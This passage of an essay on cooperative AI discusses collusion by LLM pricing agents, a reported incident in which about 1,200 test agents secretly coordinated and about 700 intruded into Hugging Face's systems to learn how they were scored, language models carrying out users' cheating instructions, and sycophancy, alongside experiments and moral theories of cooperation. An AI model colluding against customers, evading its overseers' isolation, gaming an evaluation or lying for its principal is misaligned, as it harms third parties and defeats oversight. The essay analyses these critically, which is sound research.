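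Sellers can also collude by dividing a market. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models running such firms divided several products between them without communicating directly. For example, suppose there are two products that cost nothing to make, and each sells for 12 minus the number of units of it on the market. If two firms compete in both, each makes 4 units of each product, the price is 4, and each firm earns 32. If each firm takes one product, it makes 6 units, sells them for 6 each and earns 36. Together the firms gain 8, while buyers lose 28. An observer might mistake this for each firm specialising in what it does best.

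### Competition law looks for an agreement

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law forbids agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", which are looser but still involve more than each firm adapting to its rivals' prices. There is a good reason to require more than adaptation. A baker who checks a rival's prices before setting her own has done nothing wrong, and it isn't clear how she could obey a law against reacting to them.

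Some AI agents make the kind of agreement that the law addresses. In the simulated market of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models told only to maximise profit used an optional chat channel to form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. A court could read such messages, but it would still have to decide whether the messages committed the firms, which hadn't asked for a cartel.

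Fish and colleagues' agents left no such messages, and merchants who use such agents may all be acting in good faith. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't. They quote a May 2026 speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He is right that firms should understand their pricing software, but a firm could understand it completely and still have made no agreement with anyone.

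Proof of goal alignment wouldn't close this gap. Suppose each baker tells her agent to maximise profit within the law. If the law forbids only agreements, both agents could charge $4 and still follow their instructions exactly. Legislators could forbid the high price itself, but regulators would then need to know the competitive price, which is much harder to establish in a real market than in a simulated one. They could also regulate how firms set up their agents, but Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that inspecting the model and the prompt wouldn't be enough. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) reports that prohibitions in prompts may fail when collusion is profitable, while outside enforcement during operation can reduce it. An aligned agent would obey a prohibition if its principal really wanted it to, but the bakers profit from the high price and may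 not want that.

### Agents that cooperated against their developer's wishes

The bakeries' agents serve their principals at other people's expense. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, agents cooperated in ways that even their principal didn't want. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and meant to keep the agents isolated. Törnberg (2026) reports in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and shared out the work. About 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, looking for information about the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

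These agents were clearly not goal-aligned, so we can't infer from the incident what aligned agents would do. It shows only that agents can cooperate well with one another without cooperating with people. That is easy to forget when agents help each other in ways we would admire in humans. Homeland Security News Wire's *Artificial Altruism* describes the agents as altruistic because some sacrificed themselves for the good of the group.

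Nandi and Eliott (2025), in *Cooperation as a Black Box*, criticise two steps that observers tend to take without noticing. Observers see agents coordinating and call it cooperation, and then they treat cooperation as a sign that the agents are morally aligned. In many standard tests, the agents have only learned to maximise a shared reward. Nandi and Eliott compare this to the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which follow very simple rules but look to observers as if they had complex intentions.

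The vocabulary of game theory makes it easy to assume that more cooperation is always better. In the bakeries' game, "cooperating" means charging $4. A researcher who scored pricing agents by their joint payoff would give a cartel the highest mark. A cartel would also score highest on the measure of collective capability that Sourbut and colleagues use, if the bakers are the only principals. Nandi and Eliott don't offer better definitions, and new ones might not help much. To notice what is wrong with the cartel, the researcher has to include its effects on customers.

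### Skills that help people threaten and exclude

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) called for research on making AI better at cooperation and discussed how this could do harm. One danger is exclusion. Better cooperation benefits the people who cooperate but can hurt those outside the group, as when online reputation systems help criminals trust each other. Societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam. Another danger is coercion, or getting something from people through threats or force, which can draw on the same abilities as cooperation. Someone who understands what a business partner needs also knows where he is vulnerable, and an agent that can make a binding promise to pay can probably make a binding threat too.

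We can't simply remove the coercive skills, because cooperation often depends on them. People sign contracts partly because a court can punish whoever breaks them. The farmers' deposit worked because they could lose it. Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. For example, a legal contract needs every party's consent, whereas one party can commit to a threat without anyone else's consent. But the bakers could both consent to a contract against their customers, so favouring such skills would reduce coercion without preventing exclusion.

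Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless think that large increases in cooperative skill will usually do more good than harm if they are widely distributed. They argue partly that coercive skills tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gains much advantage over the other, but if two business partners both become better at finding deals, both gain. They also point out that larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation have tended to prevail in history, from tribes to cities to states.

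It matters that cooperative skills are widely distributed. If the 200 customers could organise as easily as the two bakers, they could promise all their business to any bakery that charged $3. A bakery that accepted would earn $400 instead of $270, and the high price would collapse. But if only the bakers have agents that are good at organising, the customers can't respond. The historical argument is less convincing, because large states also conquered people who hadn't agreed to join them. And some of those affected, such as future generations, can't use cooperative skills at all, however good the software.

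### Does morality consist in cooperation?

Theories that tie morality closely to cooperation need to explain what is wrong with a cartel and what we owe to those who can't cooperate. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues for one such theory, morality-as-cooperation, in which moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Wherever the records included a moral judgment of the behaviour, people regarded it as good, with one exception.

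This is good evidence about what people consider moral, but it is less helpful for deciding who is right when two kinds of cooperation conflict. A baker who charges $3 may feel that she has let the other baker down, and her customers may feel that she has finally treated them fairly. Curry's theory can explain both reactions. A defender could add that the cartel solves the bakers' problem by creating a larger one for the town, and that the larger group should come first. That seems right, but the reason is that customers matter as much as bakers, which doesn't follow from the fact that people value cooperation.

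Morality-as-cooperation also has a problem with parties who don't need each other. In *Part III*, an online essay on the approach lists ways it can fail. People who deal mainly with their own group have little reason to cooperate with anyone else, and the same is true of parties that are self-sufficient or strong enough to take what they want. The essay argues that advanced AI systems would probably keep cooperating with humans for as long as humans had something of economic value to offer. If our moral standing depended on being useful, we could lose it when we were no longer needed.

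Rawls's account of society as a fair system of cooperation deals better with the bakery cartel. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he distinguishes cooperation from merely coordinated activity. People who cooperate follow publicly recognised rules that they accept as proper, on terms that each of them can reasonably accept if everyone else does. The customers belong to the same society as the bakers and have no reason to accept the cartel's terms. By Rawls's standard, the cartel makes the town less cooperative, so he doesn't have to call it successful cooperation that happens to be bad.

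However, Rawls assumes that citizens are fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. Martha Nussbaum objects in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that this leaves out people with severe disabilities, and animals, when the basic principles of justice are chosen. Other people would gain nothing, at least economically, from a bargain with a man who has a brain injury and will never be able to work, trade or vote. Gauthier, who bases morality on mutual advantage, accepts that such a morality excludes people who can't contribute. Most people would take this as a reason to reject his theory.

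Rawls replies that we should start with the central case and extend the theory afterwards. He did this for future generations, who can't give us anything back, by asking what each generation would want earlier ones to have saved. Nussbaum thinks postponing the question is unfair, because the principles will already reflect the interests of those who could contribute. Cynthia Stark proposed a compromise in 2007. She would keep the assumption of full cooperation when people choose the principles but drop it when they choose a constitution, so that the constitution guarantees a minimum to those who can't work.

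T. M. Scanlon goes further in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, and a person can have a reason to reject a principle without contributing anything. A trustee could also object on behalf of someone who can't speak for himself. This protects the injured man much better than Stark's minimum does, because his claim no longer depends on a later stage of the theory. But cooperation is then not the source of his claim. Nussbaum draws a similar conclusion when she bases people's entitlements on their dignity. The replies are most convincing where they no longer require people to contribute in order to be protected, and cooperation then becomes something morality has to regulate.

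### When a gain in cooperation is good

Cooperation can be good even if some outsiders lose by it. If two bakers shared an oven, halved their costs and sold bread for $2, a third baker would lose customers. Few people would want to forbid this, because the third baker also benefits from living in a town where others may compete to serve her. The outsiders' losses should come from rules that they could reasonably accept without knowing whether they would be buying or selling. The shared oven plausibly meets this condition, unlike the cartel.

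The gain must also be real for the people who cooperate. A man who hands over his wallet to save his life is better off than if he had refused, and so is the robber. To exclude such cases, we must compare the result with what each would have had if nobody had made a threat. Even without threats, the terms may be unfair to one party, and the rules discussed for Alma and Beth's water give different answers about when they are.

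People who can't bargain, contribute or complain need someone who can object for them. For the injured man, this could be a guardian with the right to go to court. People who aren't born yet are harder to represent, and anyone who claims to speak for them may get their interests wrong.

Secrecy is often a warning sign. The bakers would find it hard to defend their prices at a town meeting, and OpenAI's agents used a channel that nobody had authorised. But a network that hides refugees from a murderous government also works in secret and against the government's interests. Secrecy gives us a reason to find out who loses from the cooperation and whether they have a fair complaint.

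## How does AI change the way people cooperate with each other?

Unlike the farmers and bakers in the earlier examples, real people often don't do what pays them best. Economists study this with the public goods game. Four players each receive some money and privately decide how much of it to put into a shared pot. The researcher multiplies the pot by, say, 1.6 and divides it equally among them. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 40 cents of it back, so the game is a social dilemma. Most people contribute something anyway. Many are *conditional cooperators*, who give more when others do. Contributions usually decline when the game is repeated.

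AI can enter such a game as another player, as a delegate acting for a player, or as something people used before they met. Many of the experiments below used very simple bots or language models that are now old, and in one of the largest, the players whom the researchers described as machines were all people.

### When the other player is a machine

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effect of what a machine does from the effect of knowing that it is a machine. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes told them truthfully which it was and sometimes didn't. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that the bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were bots.

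In nine experiments with several two-person games, Karpus and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Exploitation*, found that people returned cooperation less often when it came from a machine than when it came from a person, and took advantage of machines more. Distrust didn't explain the difference, because participants expected machines to be as cooperative as people.

Researchers call this shortfall the *machine penalty*. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a public goods game with nearly 2,000 people, who played 20 rounds in groups of four. Every player was human, but the researchers told the members of some groups that their three partners were machines, so clumsy play by a real machine couldn't explain any difference. In the basic version, people who believed their partners were machines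 contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer tokens per round (95% confidence interval). This may exaggerate each person's initial reluctance, because everyone in these groups held the same belief, and a small pot in one round discourages contributions in the next.

Makovi and colleagues then let some players spend money to reward or punish each other. Either option alone raised contributions, but the machine penalty remained. It disappeared when players had both options (the interval ran from −1.5 to 2.3 tokens). This may be because people who thought they were playing with machines tended to cut their contributions after earning two or three rewards, as if to see whether they could get the same rewards for less. They stopped doing this when others could also punish them, although players used punishment at only 2–4% of opportunities. Makovi and colleagues hadn't predicted this pattern and present the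 explanation as exploratory.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) found that people cooperated about as much when they were told their group included an AI as when they were told it was all human. In the experiment, 236 people played ten rounds in groups of three humans and one bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Each player could contribute up to 100 tokens per round. Average contributions started at 40–50 tokens and fell to 30–40 under both labels. The estimated difference between the labels was 0.4 tokens, and a statistical test ruled out differences larger than 5 in either direction. Participants then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a supposed member of the same group, and the label again made no clear difference. Mutzner and colleagues call this *bounded normative equivalence*, meaning that in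 this setting the same norms guided people's contributions with or without a supposed AI in the group.

This result is easy to over-interpret, because the bot's behaviour didn't matter much either. Some bots contributed all 100 tokens every round, some matched the group's previous average, and some never gave anything, but people's contributions didn't differ significantly with the type of bot. If people barely responded to a bot that gave nothing for ten rounds, their lack of response to its label is less surprising. The analysis also accounted for differences between individuals but not between groups, even though the three people in a group influenced each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than reported.

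| Experiment | Supposed partners | What players saw after each round | Effect of the machine label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makovi and colleagues | Three machines | The group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less |
| Makovi and colleagues | Three machines | Each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens less |
| Makovi and colleagues | One or two machines, the rest human | The group's total | No clear difference |
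| Mutzner and colleagues | One machine, two humans | The group's total | Less than 5 tokens in 100 |

The number of machines explains the results better than how much players could see. Mutzner and colleagues think the penalty may have been absent partly because players saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the AI had done. But Makovi and colleagues found a penalty even when players saw only the total, and in their experiment it disappeared when one or two of the partners were supposedly human. Someone who contributes to a pot shared with two other people still helps them, but if all her partners are machines, her generosity may not help anyone.

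How well people treat a machine depends on who gets the money it earns. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions from more than 160 studies and found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to this money and what participants were told about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous to a machine, and returned its favours more, if they knew that a person would receive its payoff. When an AI agent acts for someone, that person benefits from what it earns, so experiments in which nobody benefits probably overstate how badly people would treat each other's agents. People may still treat these agents somewhat worse than they treat humans, because in the bargaining experiment mentioned earlier, players described as AI earned less even when they were described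 as delegates for humans.

People's willingness to cooperate with a machine also depends on how it behaves. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played social dilemma games with language models that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas and could talk to them before playing. Only the fair models got people to cooperate about as often as they did with other humans, even though these models, like the human players, sometimes broke their promises. An agent that is always kind may do worse than a fair one because people learn that they can exploit it, as Karpus and colleagues' participants did.

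### When a machine acts for a person

At the clinic, a patient could tell her AI assistant to describe a dull ache as severe pain. Or she could tell it to get her the earliest possible appointment, without asking how it will do so. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people are more willing to cheat when they can give the second kind of instruction (*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 2025).

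Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while falsely reporting ten sixes earned 60. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
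| --- | --- |
| They reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were nearly the same in a study of 597 people who had no choice about delegating and a study of 801 people in which delegating was optional and about half of those offered a program used it. Köbis and colleagues think that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a dial or a set of examples lets them profit from cheating without explicitly telling the program to cheat. The figure for the dial may overstate how much people cheated, though, because only one of its seven settings, "maximize accuracy", counted as honest. Someone who chose a middle setting because it looked like a reasonable compromise counted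 as a partial cheat.

In a further study, which used a dice task, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. They asked for cheating about equally often from each. In this study and another on tax evasion, human agents carried out about 25–40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. A firm prohibition at the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning, including general reminders about honesty.

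The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. But proof of goal alignment would not solve this problem, because a model that misreports a die roll when its principal wants it to is pursuing her goal. Some of the human agents refused to cheat, which protected whoever would have lost money. In the tax study, that was the Red Cross, which received 35% of the income that participants declared. Replacing reluctant human agents with perfectly obedient AI agents removes this protection unless the principals become more honest.

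Delegation can also make people more cooperative. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group can keep their remaining money only if their contributions reach a shared target, much as towns along a river are all at risk unless they pay for a high enough dyke. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people behaved more prosocially when they acted through artificial agents. One possible reason is that people who program an agent in advance can't change their minds halfway through when others contribute too little. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, investigated what is lost when people translate their intentions into a program. These experiments are consistent with the dice task, since reaching the target benefits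 the principal as well as the group, while reporting a die roll honestly only costs her money.

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, used simulations to explore what rules for AI agents might make people more cooperative. They simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Players with higher payoffs left more copies of themselves in the next generation, so their strategies spread. In groups of five, each player could contribute 1 to a shared pot, which was multiplied by a factor *r* and divided equally among the group. A player who contributes gets back *r*/5 of her own contribution, so she recovers it only if *r* is at least 5, whatever the others do. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's neighbours with AI agents and compared three rules for the agents.

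Under the first rule, agents always contributed. This made the pot larger, but it didn't change what a player lost by contributing, so the players cooperated no more than before. Under the second rule, each player decided how often the agents around her contributed. The players evolved to keep their own money and make the agents contribute. If *r* is 3, each contributing agent adds 0.6 to the player's payoff at no cost to her.

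That last assumption means these agents aren't delegates in the usual sense. Hintze and Adami compare them to self-driving cars that a driver programs to let her merge from a slip road, so that the cars wait instead of her. If an agent had to contribute its principal's own money, each contribution would cost her 1 and return 0.6, so an agent that served her perfectly would contribute nothing. The simulation is therefore about people who can use agents at someone else's expense, not people who are selfish themselves but happy to pay for a generous agent.

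Under the third rule, agents copied the player. If she contributed, so did they. With *k* neighbours, of whom a fraction ρ are agents, her decision to contribute now adds 1 + ρ*k* contributions to the pot, so it pays when

$$r\ge\frac{k+1}{1+\rho k}$$

In a group of five, *k* is 4. The threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 if a quarter of the neighbours are agents, and to about 1.7 if half are. The simulated players started to cooperate at roughly these thresholds.

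Michigan State University announced the publication of Hintze and Adami's study in an article titled *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), with a subtitle about agents that "override natural human greed". But the study had no human participants, and greed was an assumption of its model. That assumption doesn't fit Mutzner and colleagues' participants very well, since they contributed a third to a half of their tokens when playing in groups of four with a multiplier of 1.5, far below the threshold of 4. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that emotions and social norms influence people, and that real agents couldn't copy a player without error. Other models give different results. In some of those described in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a few agents that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation, depending on how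 strongly people favour strategies that pay better.

### When people deal with each other again

People may cooperate less when they know that others might be using AI, even if they can't use it themselves. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had participants play a single round of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. Nobody in the first group of 81 people could use AI. The 80 people in the second group couldn't use it either, but knew that some of their partners might. The second group contributed 22% less on average (7.39 tokens, compared with 9.53), a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.042). They also felt less close to their partners, by about one point on an 11-point scale.

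The participants' estimate of how much others would consider appropriate fell from 8.64 to 6.61 tokens. How much they expected their partners to give hardly differed (7.79 and 7.28 tokens), so the reason doesn't seem to be that they expected much less from their partners. In Bicchieri's terms, the normative expectation weakened more than the empirical one. The participants weren't necessarily wrong to be wary. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked two language models for advice on the same game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

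People in the second group may also have contributed less because they resented being denied something that others could use. They might have been just as annoyed if their partners had been allowed to consult a human expert, such as an economist. A third group, in which some partners could do this, would help to separate suspicion of AI from resentment at unequal treatment.

Suspicion also affects how people judge messages. In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships*, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people chat using software that suggested replies. The suggestions made messages more cheerful, and people rated partners who used them as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggested replies rated that partner lower. The suggestions worked best when they went unnoticed, similar to what Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues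 found with bots.

An AI assistant can affect a relationship between two people even if only one of them uses it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on language models that tell users what they want to hear. Some participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. The experiments measured intentions, not whether participants later apologised. Still, the result suggests that giving users what they want from a conversation can harm people outside it.

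None of this shows whether people lose the habit of cooperating when a machine does it for them, as the nurses might after their assistants take over the shift swaps. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues, which Yasseri and colleagues also discuss. In 150 pairs, people remotely drove small robotic cars towards each other on a road where one of them had to give way. Without assistance, pairs tended to develop a habit of taking turns. Automatic braking and automatic steering both prevented crashes. Braking left the drivers to settle who should go first, and it made them more willing to give way. Steering settled this for them by swerving, which prevented the habit from forming, and the pairs still didn't take turns after the researchers switched it off.

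One would expect this if people learn to cooperate by having to work things out together. But the drivers met as strangers, so automatic steering prevented a habit from forming rather than destroying an existing one. Nurses who have swapped favours on a ward for ten years might respond quite differently, while new nurses might be more like the drivers.

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested whether kindness from a bot spreads. They gave Reddit users small symbolic awards from either an account that looked human or one openly presented as a bot. Each award came with a message praising the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or saying that the user had won a lottery. The 2,442 cases included a control group that got no award. Recipients were more likely to write back to the human-looking account, but no kind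 of award made them post more in the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them post less.

That last result could be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons they made but reported uncorrected p-values, 0.027 for the number of posts and comments and 0.009 for their total length. With eight kinds of award to compare with the control group, the usual corrected threshold would be about 0.006, and neither value is below it. The lack of a positive effect is more informative, but it concerns a brief message from a stranger and doesn't show how people would respond to months of conversation with an assistant.

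### How Jonker's conjectures hold up

None of these experiments tests Jonker's first conjecture, that AI redistributes social capital by replacing personal ties with impersonal intermediaries. Almost all the participants were strangers who would never meet again, so they had no ties to lose and no position in a network. Participants in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment felt less close to their partners, but this is at most a hint, because those partners were anonymous.

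His second conjecture was that people will come to treat each other more as they treat AI agents. For this to harm cooperation, people must treat AI agents worse than they treat each other, and the habit must carry over to people. The experiments support the first condition when people face only machines, but not when a machine is one member of a mostly human group. There is little evidence for the second. Mutzner and colleagues found no sign that playing with a supposed AI made people less cooperative in the next game. That is weak evidence against the conjecture, because the AI label hadn't affected their behaviour, so there was no effect to carry over.

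The machine penalty may even be a reason to doubt the second conjecture. It shows that people can treat machines and humans differently, and someone who does so can be rude to a machine all day without being rude to her colleagues. We don't know whether people can keep this up, and it may get harder as machines become more like humans.

Shirado and colleagues' result is the best evidence that AI can weaken cooperation between people after they stop using it. The drivers lacked practice in dealing with each other, rather than treating each other like machines. This fits Jonker's argument about what people learn at work better than it fits either conjecture. The experiment didn't test his claim that female-sounding assistants could reinforce expectations about women, because nobody measured how participants treated women afterwards.

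### What a short game can't show about lasting norms

When a participant in a cooperation game contributes 45 of her 100 tokens to a pot she shares with strangers, she is probably applying norms she learned over many years elsewhere, and half an hour with a bot is unlikely to change them. So a game may show that people apply their existing norms to groups that include machines, without showing what those norms will be after a decade with machines.

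Games also leave out some of the ways norms change. In real life, people choose whom to work with, hear about each other's conduct, and complain to a manager. They are also joined by new members who never knew the old arrangement. If a tenth of a ward's nurses leave and are replaced each year, about 65% of the staff will be new after ten years. The norm could disappear even if no nurse changed her behaviour. An experiment that follows the same four people for 20 rounds can't detect this.

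Because of these omissions, the real effects of AI could be larger or smaller than they appear in a game. Friends might forgive each other for using AI when strangers wouldn't, but a small reluctance to cooperate might also grow as people respond to each other's reluctance. Han and colleagues list the connection between short experiments and long-term change as an open question. They suggest experiments that vary the share of AI agents and how transparent they are, along with mathematical models fitted to both experimental and field data. Such models would help researchers extrapolate, but checking them would still require observing real groups for long enough.

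A hospital group with 40 wards could introduce shift-swapping assistants on 20 wards chosen by lottery and wait two years before introducing them on the rest. Before the start and every six months afterwards, researchers would ask the nurses what they expect colleagues to do when someone needs cover, and what they think colleagues expect of them. They would also record who asks whom for help, to test Jonker's conjecture about social capital. At the end of the two years, all 40 wards would arrange their shifts without assistants for a month. If nurses on the wards that had used assistants then helped each other less than nurses on the other wards, that would be evidence of a lasting effect. Researchers could also compare experienced nurses with new ones to see whether people had lost the habit of helping or never acquired it.

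Such a trial would need many wards, because nurses on the same ward influence each other. Forty wards with 20 nurses each would include 800 nurses. If the correlation between nurses on the same ward were 0.1, they would provide only about as much information as 276 independent participants (800 / (1 + 19 × 0.1)). The nurses would also use AI at home and elsewhere at work, which would make the two groups of wards more alike. Two years may also be too short for a norm to disappear, and the assistants may be out of date by then.

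### How much cooperation is convenience worth?

Suppose the trial showed clearly that the assistants saved each nurse three hours a month, but that during the month without them, colleagues granted 60% of requests for cover on the wards that had used assistants, compared with 75% on the others. The hospital would still have to decide whether the time saved was worth the drop in help. That might depend on how often the assistants fail, which the hospital could find out. It would also depend on whether nurses' willingness to help each other matters only because it keeps the ward running, or also because it is part of what makes the ward a good place to work.

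The average also might not show who gained. If nurses used to do favours mainly for their friends, the assistants might help a shy newcomer get her first free weekend while a popular colleague lost an advantage. Someone who cares most about equal access to time off could welcome the same figures that someone else sees as evidence of a loss of community.

People also disagree about whether one may trade honesty for other benefits at all. In the tax study, principals intended to declare about 83% of their income when they instructed a machine and 85% when they instructed a person. With a 35% tax, that difference costs the Red Cross about 70 cents for every $100 earned. If the machine saved the principals time worth more than that, someone who only added up gains and losses would approve, especially if the principals could make up the charity's loss, but someone who thinks the lie itself wrongs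 the charity would not.

The experiments on disclosure raise the same disagreement. If bots elicit more cooperation when people mistake them for humans, then hiding that they are bots could make everyone in a game richer. Makovi and colleagues point out that this would conflict with the transparency that many ethical codes for AI require. An experiment can measure how much disclosure reduces cooperation, but people might reasonably want to know whether they are dealing with a bot even if it costs them money.

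## Whose norms should AI agents follow, and when may they depart from them?

People expect many things of strangers, such as being told when they are dealing with a bot, and a principal rarely thinks to mention these expectations to her agent. A woman who sends an agent to book a table doesn't tell it to cancel if she falls ill, or warn it against booking three restaurants so she can choose on the night. The agent has to get its standards from somewhere, and people from different places, professions and religions would give it different ones. Proof of goal alignment guarantees only that the agent will follow the standards she wants it to follow, and she may not want it to follow any.

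### What people do and what they approve of

A norm in Bicchieri's sense depends on what people expect others to do and to approve of, so it can exist while nobody follows it. According to her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a norm exists if enough people know the rule and would follow it if they had those expectations. Suppose all the tenants in a building would sweep the stairs if their neighbours did, but each thinks the others don't. The stairs will stay dirty until somebody gives the tenants a reason to expect their neighbours to sweep.

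An agent that learns only from behaviour can learn what people do without learning what they approve of. Suppose that everybody in an office drinks coffee in the morning and nobody reads a colleague's letters. Both patterns look equally regular in the data, though a newcomer would cause offence only by reading the letters, not by drinking tea. If most people come late to meetings and everyone resents it, an agent that copies them will come late too. More data may not help much, because people seldom break a strong norm, so others seldom show disapproval. If people open one in a thousand letters that aren't theirs, and get a rebuke half the time, the agent will find about 50 rebukes in 100,000 such letters.

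Language models also learn from what people write, which includes plenty of praise and complaint. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that models have already learned that a cleaner should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, a distinction that AI researchers in 2016 considered hard to teach. They define a norm as behaviour that a community encourages through shared patterns of approval and disapproval. But some norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are implicit, meaning that nobody can state them precisely. People also avoid writing down norms that they would be embarrassed to defend.

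Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, tried to extract unwritten norms from a simple game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross the same junction first. Each started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first across gained 50, but a collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150. From 3,456 rounds between 96 people, the researchers identified three features of the rounds that went well. It was clear early who would go first, one player pressed ahead while the other gave way, and the player with the better position or speed usually had priority.

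They put these principles into a language model's instructions. Since the model was too slow to play live, they trained a small program to imitate its decisions. When people played with this program, the two players together scored nearly four times as much as with a program based on the model without the principles, and 43% more than two people did. A simpler instruction, to put avoiding collisions first, came within about 12% of that score. In games between programs, those trained to copy human play did worse than the one with the principles. Copying only the most successful rounds was no better, since a program trained that way had no examples of people recovering from a bad start.

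Success was measured in points, though, and nobody asked the players what they thought others ought to do. Even when neither side had the better position or speed, the car tended to go first, presumably because the pedestrian had more to lose in a collision. Respecting such advantages is useful. Two copies of the same program scored much better with this principle because it settled which of them should yield. On a real street, it could mean that people stand back for cars because cars can hurt them, whether or not anyone approves.

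### Four standards for finding a flat

Ines and Ruth are each looking for a flat in a district where most landlords belong to one ethnic group and quietly favour applicants from it. Ines belongs to the group, but Ruth doesn't. Each tells her AI assistant to get her a flat there. Ines's assistant could mention her family in the first line of every message. Ruth's surname would reveal that she is not from the group, so her assistant could leave it out until a landlord has offered a viewing. It could also falsely claim that her grandmother came from one of the group's villages.

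The landlords may not be following a norm at all. One may prefer tenants of his own group whatever anybody else thinks. Another may be happy to let to Ruth but fear the disapproval of his neighbours, who may privately feel as he does. Their letting records would be identical, but learning what the neighbours really think could change the second landlord's decision and probably wouldn't change the first's.

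Perhaps AI assistants should simply follow local conventions. Leibo and colleagues defend a version of this view in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025). In the title's image, which comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, the patches are communities with lasting differences in values, and the stitches are conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Their best argument is that people have managed to live together without agreeing on values, whereas a search for one correct set of values tends to end with some groups imposing theirs on others. They would let each community adapt the AI systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society.

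The main objection is that local conventions can be unjust, as in Ruth's case. Leibo and colleagues accept this, citing slavery and the thankless office tasks that fall mostly on women. But they deny that their view is relativism, arguing that researchers can rigorously study which techniques prevent and settle conflict, even though the content of norms varies. That helps when an injustice causes conflict, but quiet discrimination, such as Ruth getting no reply, causes very little. The limits set by the wider society might protect her, but then we need to know what those limits should be.

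They could be whatever everyone affected would agree to, Ruth included. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose this standard, whose great attraction is that nobody simply imposes terms on anyone else. An agent can't assemble every landlord and applicant before it sends a message, so it may use shortcuts. It can apply an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate the negotiation. It should choose the shortcut *m* that achieves

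$$\max_{m}\;E\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

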